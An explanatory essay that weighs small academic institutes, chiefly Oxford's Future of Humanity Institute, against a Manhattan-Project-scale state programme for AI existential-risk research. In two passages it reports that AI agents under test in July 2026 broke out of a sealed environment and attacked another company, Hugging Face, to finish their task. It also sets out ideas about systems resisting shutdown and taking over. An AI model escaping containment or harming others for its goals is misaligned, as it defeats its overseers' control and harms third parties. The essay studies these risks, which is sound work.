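# Should AI existential risk be studied in small academic institutes or in a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project?

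## What are the two ways of organising the research, and what is in dispute?

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), a Current Affairs essay critical of his ideas. For years afterwards, the people who studied such risks full-time worked in a few small, largely donor-funded institutes, many of them at universities. Some people think the problem is too large and urgent for this approach and want a government to mobilise as the United States did to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

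### The risk and the research

The argument for the risk requires little technical knowledge. In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris starts from three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If he is right, people will at some point build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system would not have to hate people to harm them. Harris compares its attitude to that of builders towards ants on a building site, and thinks that even a slight divergence between its goals and human goals could be fatal.

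His assumptions imply only that superintelligence will arrive. The danger also depends on nobody knowing how to give such a system the goals its makers want it to have. Alignment research studies how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since 2001, describes the task more starkly in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* as shaping the wants and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone.

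Small failures of this sort already happen. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing inside a sealed computing environment broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them finish their task. By November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was telling a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to keep AI systems under human control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

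Research on existential risk includes several kinds of work, which need very different resources. Philosophers and strategists ask how likely the catastrophes are, whether anyone can reduce the odds, and how to weigh the needs of future generations against those of the living. The New Republic's *The Scientists Preparing for The Apocalypse* describes researchers at Oxford asking these questions. Theorists use mathematics and computer science to work out how a very capable system would behave before anyone has built one. Experimenters train, test and take apart existing AI models. The most useful models for this work are often frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which companies almost always build and own. Experimenters also need compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. Policy researchers work on standards, laws and treaties. Someone thinking of the experiments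 is therefore more likely to see a need for a billion dollars than someone thinking of the philosophy.

### The small institute

The usual example of the academic arrangement is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to 2024. Its *FHI Final Report* describes a multidisciplinary group, including philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians, which Bostrom founded initially for three years. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that the institute's first funding was a small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university. Bostrom hired three researchers, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Cambridge launched a counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012. Three years later it was still a network of people without premises, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes*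 (Hebden, 2015).

Private money made these groups independent of governments and of the companies building AI, but it also left much of the field relying on a few rich men. By 2014, one of them, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was supporting at least eight institutes (Salon, *Our science fiction apocalypse*, 2014).

Chibber (2015), in *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, a feature for the news site Quartz, links the institutes to the Manhattan Project. The article begins in 1942, when a colleague warned the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, insisted that nobody build the bomb without a firm conclusion that this could not happen. The physicists did the calculations and continued. In the full text, which Scroll.in republished, Chibber treats this assessment as the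 origin of existential risk as a field, and calls the scholars of 2015 the Manhattan Project's "spiritual heirs", working "in relative obscurity". Salon had made the same connection seven months earlier.

The institutes adopted the Manhattan Project's risk assessment but not its mobilisation. The Oxford institute hung a portrait of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who ignored a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, and Chibber noticed that Oppenheimer was no hero there. AI was not yet the main worry. Chibber's feature covers extinction risks in general, and Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher who specialised in machine superintelligence, told him that what engineers were then doing with machine learning was "really not scary".

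The same feature illustrates how such a group sets its agenda. Seth Baum, who opened the independent Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in New York, said he wanted to ask which problems people should be working on, a question that engineers regard as somebody else's job. Anders Sandberg, at Oxford, said that real success would be an idea that makes the world better, or even working out which direction "better" is. A contract could not set a deadline for that kind of result.

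### The Manhattan Project

The bomb project also grew out of modest research. Between 1939 and 1941 the US government spent about $15 million on nuclear fission research, which moved at close to the ordinary pace of science. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein uses that name only for the weapons programme that followed from late 1942. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on that programme, which equalled the entire 1939–1941 budget every six days.

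The Manhattan Project took its name from the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army Corps of Engineers created in June 1942 (Scientific American, *What Was the Manhattan Project?*). In *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, Fehner and Gosling (2012) write that the Army was put in charge for security reasons, and they compare the District to a very large construction company in an extreme hurry. Brigadier General Leslie Groves commanded it. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. Nobody knew which process would produce enough bomb fuel, so Groves paid for several at once.

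At its peak the project employed 130,000 people. Workers came and went, and Wellerstein reckons that about 500,000 Americans took part at one time or another, almost 1 per cent of the civilian labour force. The bill came to $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, converts this to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein's range for present-day money is $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on the method of conversion. In its most expensive year the project took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, the same share as the Apollo moon programme at its height, and 1 per cent of federal spending, against Apollo's 2.2 per cent. (Stine puts that year at 1946, while Wellerstein's monthly figures peak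 around 1944, so the shares are approximate.)

Most of this money went on factories, not research. By Wellerstein's breakdown, Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent of the total and Hanford for 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the site best known from films and memoirs, accounted for about 4 per cent, or less than $100 million at the time. Anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for research is therefore citing a total much larger than what the project spent on research.

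Groves ran the project on what he called compartmentalisation, under which each worker knew only what the job required. Practically nobody at Oak Ridge knew what the plants were making. In February 1944 leaders in Congress gave the War Department almost a blank cheque while they "remained completely in the dark" about the project's purpose, in the words of the Congressional Research Service. Soviet spies still got in. At Los Alamos Oppenheimer discouraged talk about long-term policy or the use of the bomb, on the ground that such matters belonged to the political authorities, whereas an institute like Bostrom's exists to discuss matters of that kind.

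The Manhattan Project had a deadline, the end of the war, and a test of success that nobody could dispute. The first device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over production in January 1947.

### One name, two programmes

Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, describes the atomic bomb project as the main symbol of large-scale state science. That helps explain why people cite it when they want a government to act on AI on a very large scale, even though they have wanted opposite things from the government.

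Near the end of his talk on 29 June 2016, Harris admitted that he had no solution beyond getting more people to think about the problem, then called for "something like a Manhattan Project on the topic of artificial intelligence". He wanted the project to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to align the eventual system with human interests, "not to build it", since he thought it would inevitably be built. He spent a few seconds on the proposal and gave no budget, agency or timetable. It was vague enough that a commentator from York University could ask whether the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded that September to support good practice, was what he had hoped for. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, reports the worry about an arms race but leaves out the proposal.

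Eight years later, in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China used the phrase differently. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as War on the Rocks recounts. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Both proposals are for crash programmes: large, urgent, centrally directed efforts to reach a stated technical goal by a deadline. A safety programme is a state-funded crash programme whose goal is to learn how to make advanced AI safe. A development programme is a state-led crash programme whose goal is to build superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, which matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work), usually before a rival does. Set beside the academic institute, they look roughly like this:

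| | Academic institute | Safety programme | Development programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, foundations, research grants | A government | A government, probably with companies |
| Who sets the agenda | The researchers | A director with a state mandate | A director with a state mandate |
| Size | A handful of people upwards | Thousands, if the comparison with the bomb is serious | Thousands, plus very large data centres |
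| Secrecy | Little | Open to argument: shared results do more good, but frontier models are secret | High, to keep the work from rivals |
| Deadline | None | The arrival of superintelligence, at an unknown date | The rival's success |
| Measure of success | Better questions, and arguments that other people take up | Good grounds for trusting an advanced system; no agreed test exists | A system that works |

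Arguments about one programme often fail when applied to the other. The fear that China will build superintelligence first is a reason to build it faster. For a safety programme, it means only that time may be short, and a government with that fear might well spend the time on something else. Stealing the design of a superintelligence would give a rival a possible weapon, but a rival that copied an alignment method would probably make its own systems less dangerous to everybody, at least if its aims were tolerable.

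Under Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project showed that a state can build a new kind of device very quickly. This supports a state programme to build AGI more than one to make AI safe, because it is weaker evidence that a state can establish that a device is safe. The objection that nobody knows how to spend billions on alignment doesn't apply to a development programme, and the objection that a state project would start an arms race applies to a safety programme only if that programme starts building AGI.

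A government programme to study AI risk might turn into one that builds AI. Safety researchers want frontier models to experiment on, and a government that cannot borrow them may decide to build its own. Even Harris, who did not want his project to build AI, wanted it to find out how to build AI properly.

### The points of disagreement

There are options between a small academic institute and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But the few questions that divide supporters of the two extremes also apply to the options in between.

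One dispute is about where good ideas come from. Many researchers regard alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no agreed methods, problems or standards of success. If so, the freedom to drop a question and pick a better one may matter more than a large staff. The more the field consists of known experiments that still need to be run, the weaker this argument for small institutes.

Ideas about AI risk need to be tested, and the state is better equipped to do this. It can buy far more compute than any philosophy department can, and it can pass a law that requires a company to open its models to inspection, which no donor can do. Whether the research needs these resources and powers depends on how much of it requires frontier models.

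Each arrangement also has its own drawbacks. A small institute may depend on a single donor, or its researchers may talk mostly to one another, and ministers can ignore its work. A crash programme may bring secrecy and, with it, race dynamics, in which competing developers feel pressure to cut safety work for fear of losing to one another.

Another question is whether a government programme could succeed. Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either of the others, but most observers judge it less successful. The bomb project and Apollo each had one concrete goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and private buyers had to want the results. The comparison is imperfect, because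 energy research never took more than about 0.1 per cent of GDP in a year. Still, by her criteria, an AI development programme looks much like the bomb project. A safety programme looks more like energy research, because its goal is hard to state as a single achievement and the companies that build frontier models would have to adopt its findings.

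## Why study the risk in small academic groups?

Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford made most of the case for small academic groups in papers and conversations that were mainly about other subjects. Put together, their case has four premises. The first is that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so funders should back many people with different ideas. The second is that ordinary funders neglect problems that have no near-term use. The third is that researchers who do not depend on companies or armed forces can reach conclusions that such sponsors would dislike. The fourth is that quiet work is less likely than a national mobilisation to draw states and firms into a race. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a separate argument about when to do which kind of work.

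Even if these premises are true, they don't directly settle whether the group should have ten people or ten thousand.

### Backing people instead of projects

The Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder, interviewed Bostrom while investigating catastrophic risks from science and technology. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) records his view that AI safety was in its early days and that the best approach might be one nobody had thought of. This describes a pre-paradigmatic field, though he did not use that term. He thought individual researchers should follow whichever approach they believed in, and the field as a whole should let "many different flowers bloom".

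To choose between projects, a funder has to know which questions matter, and in 2015 nobody did. It is easier to recognise a capable person who is seriously interested in the problem. Bostrom suggested that a funder might pay such people to work on AI safety for two years, without telling them what to do, and then look at their progress. The topics he thought suitable for graduate students were cheap to study. They included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from what that person does, and how existing algorithms would behave with unlimited computing power.

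Public agencies find this sort of patronage difficult. Bostrom once suggested to an official at a funding agency that long application forms might take up researchers' time without improving decisions. The official replied that sister agencies required applications twice as long. The length protected an agency from criticism, because the agency could point to a rigorous process. That is only an anecdote, but an official who has to defend every grant will have trouble defending one that went to a clever person with no plan.

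Bostrom wanted variety, though, and a government could fund that by giving a thousand people two-year fellowships, whereas researchers at a handful of institutes may all think alike. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at its Cambridge counterpart, made this complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. It combines transhumanism (there is value in going beyond human biology), total utilitarianism (the more happy lives in the universe, the better) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now). In May 2021 Bostrom's two defining papers had 1,046 citations between them. One of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24, but it dated only from 2018,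 and Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect. Most researchers in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Their evidence is about how researchers define existential risk and why they think it matters. It is weaker evidence about technical work on alignment, where Bostrom's 2015 list ranged from mathematical theory to mainstream computer science.

### Problems without a customer

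Bostrom expected research on near-term AI to be funded anyway, but thought that problems nobody would have to face until human-level or superintelligent AI existed were likely to go unfunded. He thought philanthropists should put more money into those problems, even if they would probably never arise, because far-sighted giving does the most good where nobody else would have paid.

Universities do not automatically fill this gap. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. James Martin's gift let a few people work inside the university with less of the ordinary academic pressure, though they sometimes took on less relevant work because a grant would pay for it. So this is an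 argument for privately funded research within universities, which is much narrower than an argument for academic research in general.

Concern for reputation makes the neglect worse. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that some subjects attract crackpots, and that serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking flaky. Others work on these subjects but protect their reputations with excessive formalism or expensive apparatus, which crackpots find hard to imitate, even where simpler methods would work better. An Oxford affiliation presumably helped people whose careers were at risk to discuss human extinction in plain terms.

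Work on distant problems produces results slowly. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes a $1.5 million grant for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The applicants argued for starting early because policy on nuclear fission had lagged behind the technology, and safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. The centre opened in 2015. About three years later, in text that the Future of Life Institute added to the same page, one of its researchers, Jade Leung, said that the group had no sufficiently robust and concrete recommendations for the near term because the problem was too uncertain. Her colleague Allan Dafoe said they were still working out which problems were important and tractable. That may well have been the right answer for a young field, but it would have been of little use to a government that wanted advice.

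### Independent of whom?

A company or ministry that builds an AI system is badly placed to judge whether it is safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom suggests that this is because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but less about whether it is safe, so an optimist can stay wrong about safety for longer. Outsiders help to correct this. They may also be more willing to work on safety, because it benefits everyone, while the developer has private reasons to want a more effective system. Bostrom offered this argument tentatively and noted that an unusually altruistic developer might instead dilute its concern for safety by letting outsiders in.

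The small institutes were independent of companies and armies but still relied on money from the technology industry. Cremer and Kemp list the donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, also funded the Oxford institute, and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million. By December 2021 it had also made $196 million in grants for work on possible risks from AI, not all of them existential.

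Donors may have influenced what researchers concluded. Cremer and Kemp find it odd that the field's scholars attribute most of the risk of extinction to new technology, yet seldom ask how to stop developing it. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and recommends research into aligned AGI. Cremer and Kemp would have liked to see moratoria or surveys of citizens. People who study biological risks are more willing to recommend bans. This could be because bans are more feasible in biology, though Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing argument that they are. They suggest it is because AI, unlike dangerous experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that the field's approach matches the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

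This is evidence that donors and researchers shared a view of the world. It is much weaker evidence that the donors imposed one, because rich people may give to those they already agree with. The criticism itself is some evidence that they didn't, since two people at the institutes published a paper that attacked the founders' ideas and itemised the donors' gifts. General Groves would probably not have permitted an equivalent paper at Oak Ridge.

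Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist. They define an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The scholars' ideas had reached people with such power, even though the scholars did not make the decisions themselves. A report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing the scholars' advice to the British government. Voters can remove a minister who acts on bad advice but not the adviser who gave it. A state programme ought to be more accountable, although Congress funded the atomic bomb largely without knowing what the money was for.

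### The case for quiet

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A blueprint for a bomb is one example, but a general idea can be enough, because a competent physicist who knows that a fission bomb is possible may work out the details. Drawing attention to public information can also make it more dangerous, because an enemy would otherwise have to search through many possibilities. Bostrom wrote that even efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that on balance they reduce it.

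He also explained how military research can backfire. A country's discoveries leak to its enemies, through spies or because the enemies see what works. If discoveries leak faster as the gap widens, a country that is already far ahead gains little extra lead by investing more, and only hurries both sides towards more destructive weapons. A country with overwhelming conventional superiority might therefore be worse off if it invented a fission bomb long before its enemies could. The same argument counts against an AGI development programme in a country that already leads. By the same reasoning, announcing a Manhattan Project for AI would draw every rival government's attention to the technology, whereas a philosophy seminar would not.

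The argument is much weaker against a safety programme. In the openness paper, Bostrom worried that sharing code and science would leave the leading developers so close together that none could pause. If making a finished system safe took another six months, a careful team might lose its lead to a careless one. But he thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not give away too much else. On this view, a large public safety programme would be acceptable if it could publish its safety methods without also publishing ways to make AI more powerful.

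Openness about what AI can already do is a harder case. Bostrom thought it might make governments more likely to nationalise the leading projects, because they could see when and where to intervene. It would also help everyone else prepare. Krakovna (2016) reports in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, that people in AI safety disagreed about how much to share, and thinks many people are right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

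According to Sandberg, the Oxford institute also preferred to reach out to the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs rather than work quietly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Bostrom had a reason to publish, since he had warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire. But a bestseller attracts the kind of attention that someone who believes in quiet work would want to avoid.

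### Which work to do early

Ord's essay on the timing of work against existential risk (July 2014, according to EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*) is closer to an argument about size. Ord begins by observing that people see distant problems less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may discover that AI was not the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem clearly. Other things being equal, then, an hour of work on a particular risk is worth more the later it comes.

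Ord gave several reasons for doing some of the work early. The sooner a movement corrects its course, the more it gains. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every year that follows. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent early on persuading others to join could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, so extra people cannot fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

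He advised spending more of the next decade on setting direction, improving skills and organisations, and building the field, and leaving more of the direct research for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that such research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He based his horizon on the institute's survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk would arrive.

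Setting the direction of research suits a small group. A few philosophers can ask whether everyone is worrying about the wrong thing, and they cost little if the answer is no. But on Ord's reasoning, this phase ends. Once people can see the technology, their time is better spent on direct research, which needs staff and computers. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, the year the institute closed.

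Ord allowed for some direct research early on, to find out whether a risk was credible and to give the subject academic standing. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a stronger case for it, which Ord acknowledged in a later note to his essay. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it comes soon, only the people already working on safety can help, so each of them matters more than they would if many others had decades to contribute.

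Cotton-Barratt, who was also at the institute, put numbers on this. By "soon" he meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and by "later" 20 to 70 years. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the total effort. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline. To compare work on the soon case with work on the later case, he multiplies three ratios:

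- how likely AI is to come soon rather than later, for which the median guess of the institute's researchers was 0.22;
- how relevant present work is to the soon case compared with the later one, for which it was 1.5;
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the soon one, for which it was 10.

The product is 3.3, so preparing for AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as preparing for AI that comes later, even though the researchers thought it only about a fifth as likely. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, where work today attracts more work tomorrow, preparing for the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. He was hesitant to take either result at face value, and the individual guesses varied widely.

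The first ratio depends most obviously on the date. If early and late arrival become equally likely, the ratio rises from 0.22 to 1. With the other guesses unchanged, the first model then gives 15 in favour of the soon case, and the second gives about 3. Under either model, the balance moves towards starting direct research now.

### A hundred more people

In the conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Bostrom imagined adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development. He thought the combined effect would substantially reduce existential risk, even if faster progress in AI was itself dangerous, because the safety field was so much smaller. He didn't say how large either field was, but suppose safety has 50 researchers and development has 10,000. Adding 100 people to each would triple the number working on safety and increase the number working on development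 by 1 per cent.

This argument supports enlarging the safety field rather than keeping it small. A government that added 1,000 people to the same 50 would multiply the field by 21. The proportional gain shrinks as the field grows. Adding 100 people to a field of 150 would enlarge it by two-thirds, but adding them to a field of 5,000 would enlarge it by only 2 per cent. Headcount is also a poor measure of progress if, as Ord suspected, some of the research has to happen in sequence.

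The better reason for growing slowly is the quality of recruits. Bostrom wanted people who knew the safety literature and preferably cared about long-term outcomes. He saw less use in established AI researchers who relabelled their long-standing work as safety research, a practice that a sudden large increase in funding would encourage. Ord warned that a movement that grows fast may change its core values or become more likely to collapse. Neither estimated what rate of growth would be too fast.

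### Which reasons depended on the date

Of the arguments for small groups, the one for avoiding attention has weakened the most. It made sense before states and firms noticed how valuable advanced AI might be, but both have now noticed, and keeping a safety project small will not change that. Bostrom's narrower warning about publishing ways to make AI more powerful still holds, but it applies to groups of any size.

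Ord's reason for postponing direct research depended on the technology being far away. Researchers can now study an AI agent that has broken out of a test, which nobody could do in 2014. The field is also less neglected, since governments such as Britain's pay for tests of frontier models. Problems that will arise only with superintelligence are still likely to have few customers, and Bostrom's argument to philanthropists is still as good for those problems as it was. The case for backing many approaches holds for as long as researchers disagree about methods.

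Independence matters at any time, because a developer can always fool itself about safety, and the temptation presumably grows with the money at stake. But independence requires only that researchers answer to somebody other than the developer. A university can arrange that for ten people, and a government that was not building the AI itself could arrange it for a thousand.

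## What does the record of the Future of Humanity Institute show?

Oxford gave Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute this sort of independence for about fifteen years, then stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and closed it in 2024. The institute is probably the fullest test of the academic approach so far, but most of the evidence comes from people sympathetic to it, so their admissions of fault are more credible than their claims of success. Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, warns that his final report is neither unbiased nor complete. The most detailed outside account is *The misfit prodigy*, by the journalist Tom Ough, who also wrote a shorter version for Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from the institute's largest donor, Open Philanthropy. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with three general sentences.

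### A shelter for a few people

The institute began with James Martin's money and only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Martin's school at Oxford gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year.

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for brainpower in researchers and a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. The institute tolerated eccentrics. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in conventional journals eased over time. There were very few planning meetings, and researchers met to argue about ideas, often in a room lined with whiteboards. Bostrom also protected his own time. Tanya Singh, who was his assistant for part of her five years there, knocked on his door seven or eight times in all.

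The researchers had a lot of freedom but little job security. Sandberg writes that Oxford makes it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. This let Bostrom hire people who might not work out. Sandberg thinks it also favoured those who loved the work over careerists, though it presumably put off some good people who needed a steady job.

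The institute looked for important questions that others had neglected, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and moved on when enough other people were working on them. For the first few years it concentrated on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human minds and bodies. Around 2010 it wound down most of this work because other subjects seemed to matter more, although academics and the public were still interested in it.

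AI became a main subject at the institute partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom could make this change because he had no fixed programme to complete. The director of a state laboratory could do the same if given as much freedom, but a director with a deadline and a stated goal usually isn't.

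### What the money bought

The institute's early freedom was incomplete because some of its funding came with conditions. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement. Staff produced what the EU had paid for and tried to protect some time for the questions that interested them more. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same catastrophe models. The research led to a scoring system for that danger, but Sandberg concedes that the project was not a natural fit for the institute.

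He also quotes a worry from an online discussion that private donors might hold such work against the institute, even though it took the work on only because it lacked unrestricted money.

Sandberg lists sums from the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors that total a little over £4 million up to 2016. (The school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, but Sandberg counts another £1.2 million that came through one of its programmes up to 2014.) The success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought in much larger sums. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted the institute £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

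The institute never spent a large part of that grant, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then froze hiring altogether. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than large sums. The unspent millions support his conclusion, and they are evidence against the idea that academic research on AI risk lacked only money.

### Papers, books and people

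Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, and had another 32 papers in preparation. That is a journal paper roughly every two weeks from an institute with four salaried researchers, though unpaid associates may have written some of the papers. The count is better evidence of how hard the staff worked than of how important the work was, since Sandberg admits that they may have done a fair amount of the research to satisfy grants. The institute owes its reputation mostly to later work.

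Bostrom published two of the central claims of *Superintelligence* (2014) in 2012, after people in the small AI safety community had discussed them for some time. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, good or bad. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If both are true, a system could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a malicious goal.

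Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Ough that the picture of one system breaking out and taking over the world now looks dated, because AI seems to be developing into many systems. He thought it a little harsh to call the picture a mistake, and said AI might still develop that way. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both Baum and Bostrom. The agents did harm that nobody had asked for, because it would help them finish a task, much as Bostrom predicted in his second thesis, but they were a group of limited systems rather than a single superintelligence.

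The institute also employed the engineer Eric Drexler, who disagreed with Bostrom's picture. In 2019 he argued that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services, with little need for a system that has goals of its own. He thought companies were more likely to build AI that way.

The institute's technical research covered how to confine an AI system to answering questions, how to interrupt a learning system safely, and how to teach a system human values from human behaviour. The alignment researcher Owain Evans and two junior scholars helped create a test of AI models' truthfulness that developers were still using in 2025. The best-known technique linked to the institute is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Every major language model has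 relied on it. But Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create it after their time at Oxford, so the institute deserves much less credit for the technique than for the researchers, and only some for them. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, according to Asterisk.

Its researchers were also early to study how governments and companies might manage AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and their colleague Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a winner-takes-all race to develop AI. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance, which grew into the institute's largest team. In a much-cited survey from the same year, AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, including extinction.

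Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, brought existential risk in general to a wide audience. Eight of the institute's researchers presented to the British parliament, and several junior ones worked temporarily in government. This is good evidence that politicians listened, but it is harder to find a decision that the institute changed. Sandberg's report mostly records invitations, citations and favourable mentions.

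The influence may also have done harm. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less alert to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom thinks it is too early to tell whether the institute succeeded, though he is confident that it helped people think about such questions sooner.

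Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, was harsher, telling Ough that a good part of the research "was of low quality and maybe even harmful". She objects to sorting existential risks into separate boxes such as AI and biology, when the same institutions and incentives may be producing all of them. People on the institute's side usually reply that a small group would be unlikely to get quick results by trying to reform those institutions and incentives.

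Ough thinks that without the institute, the world would still have invented AI governance, but later and with fewer trained people. That seems about right, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal if advanced AI arrives soon.

### What Oxford contributed

The university's most useful contribution was probably its name. Bostrom's paper on the ethics of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic position, brought ideas from internet mailing lists into scholarly publishing. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the institute's first conference on AI, in 2011, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main address at another in 2013. They came even though, as Sandberg recalls, people at first derided many of the institute's subjects.

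Some of the work also needed a university for practical reasons. Martin had made his gift to Oxford rather than to Bostrom. The institute paid for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology, and only a university can award them degrees. The institute also won €2 million from the European Research Council to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty.

Much of the rest could have happened elsewhere. Bostrom published his founding papers on existential risk in 2002 and 2003, before the institute existed, so having a philosopher with time to think mattered more than having an institute. *Superintelligence* needed several years of steady salary and good critics, which a foundation could have supplied. The expert surveys and the test of truthfulness did not depend on a philosophy faculty. Training with human feedback requires models and computers, which companies had.

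The university in some ways made it harder for the institute to hire. According to Sandberg, the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines outside philosophy. The rules also favoured candidates from elite universities, which in some cases practically prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups. New staff also had to fit Oxford's pay scales. One administrator with a doctorate from Yale Law School began as an unpaid intern doing office chores.

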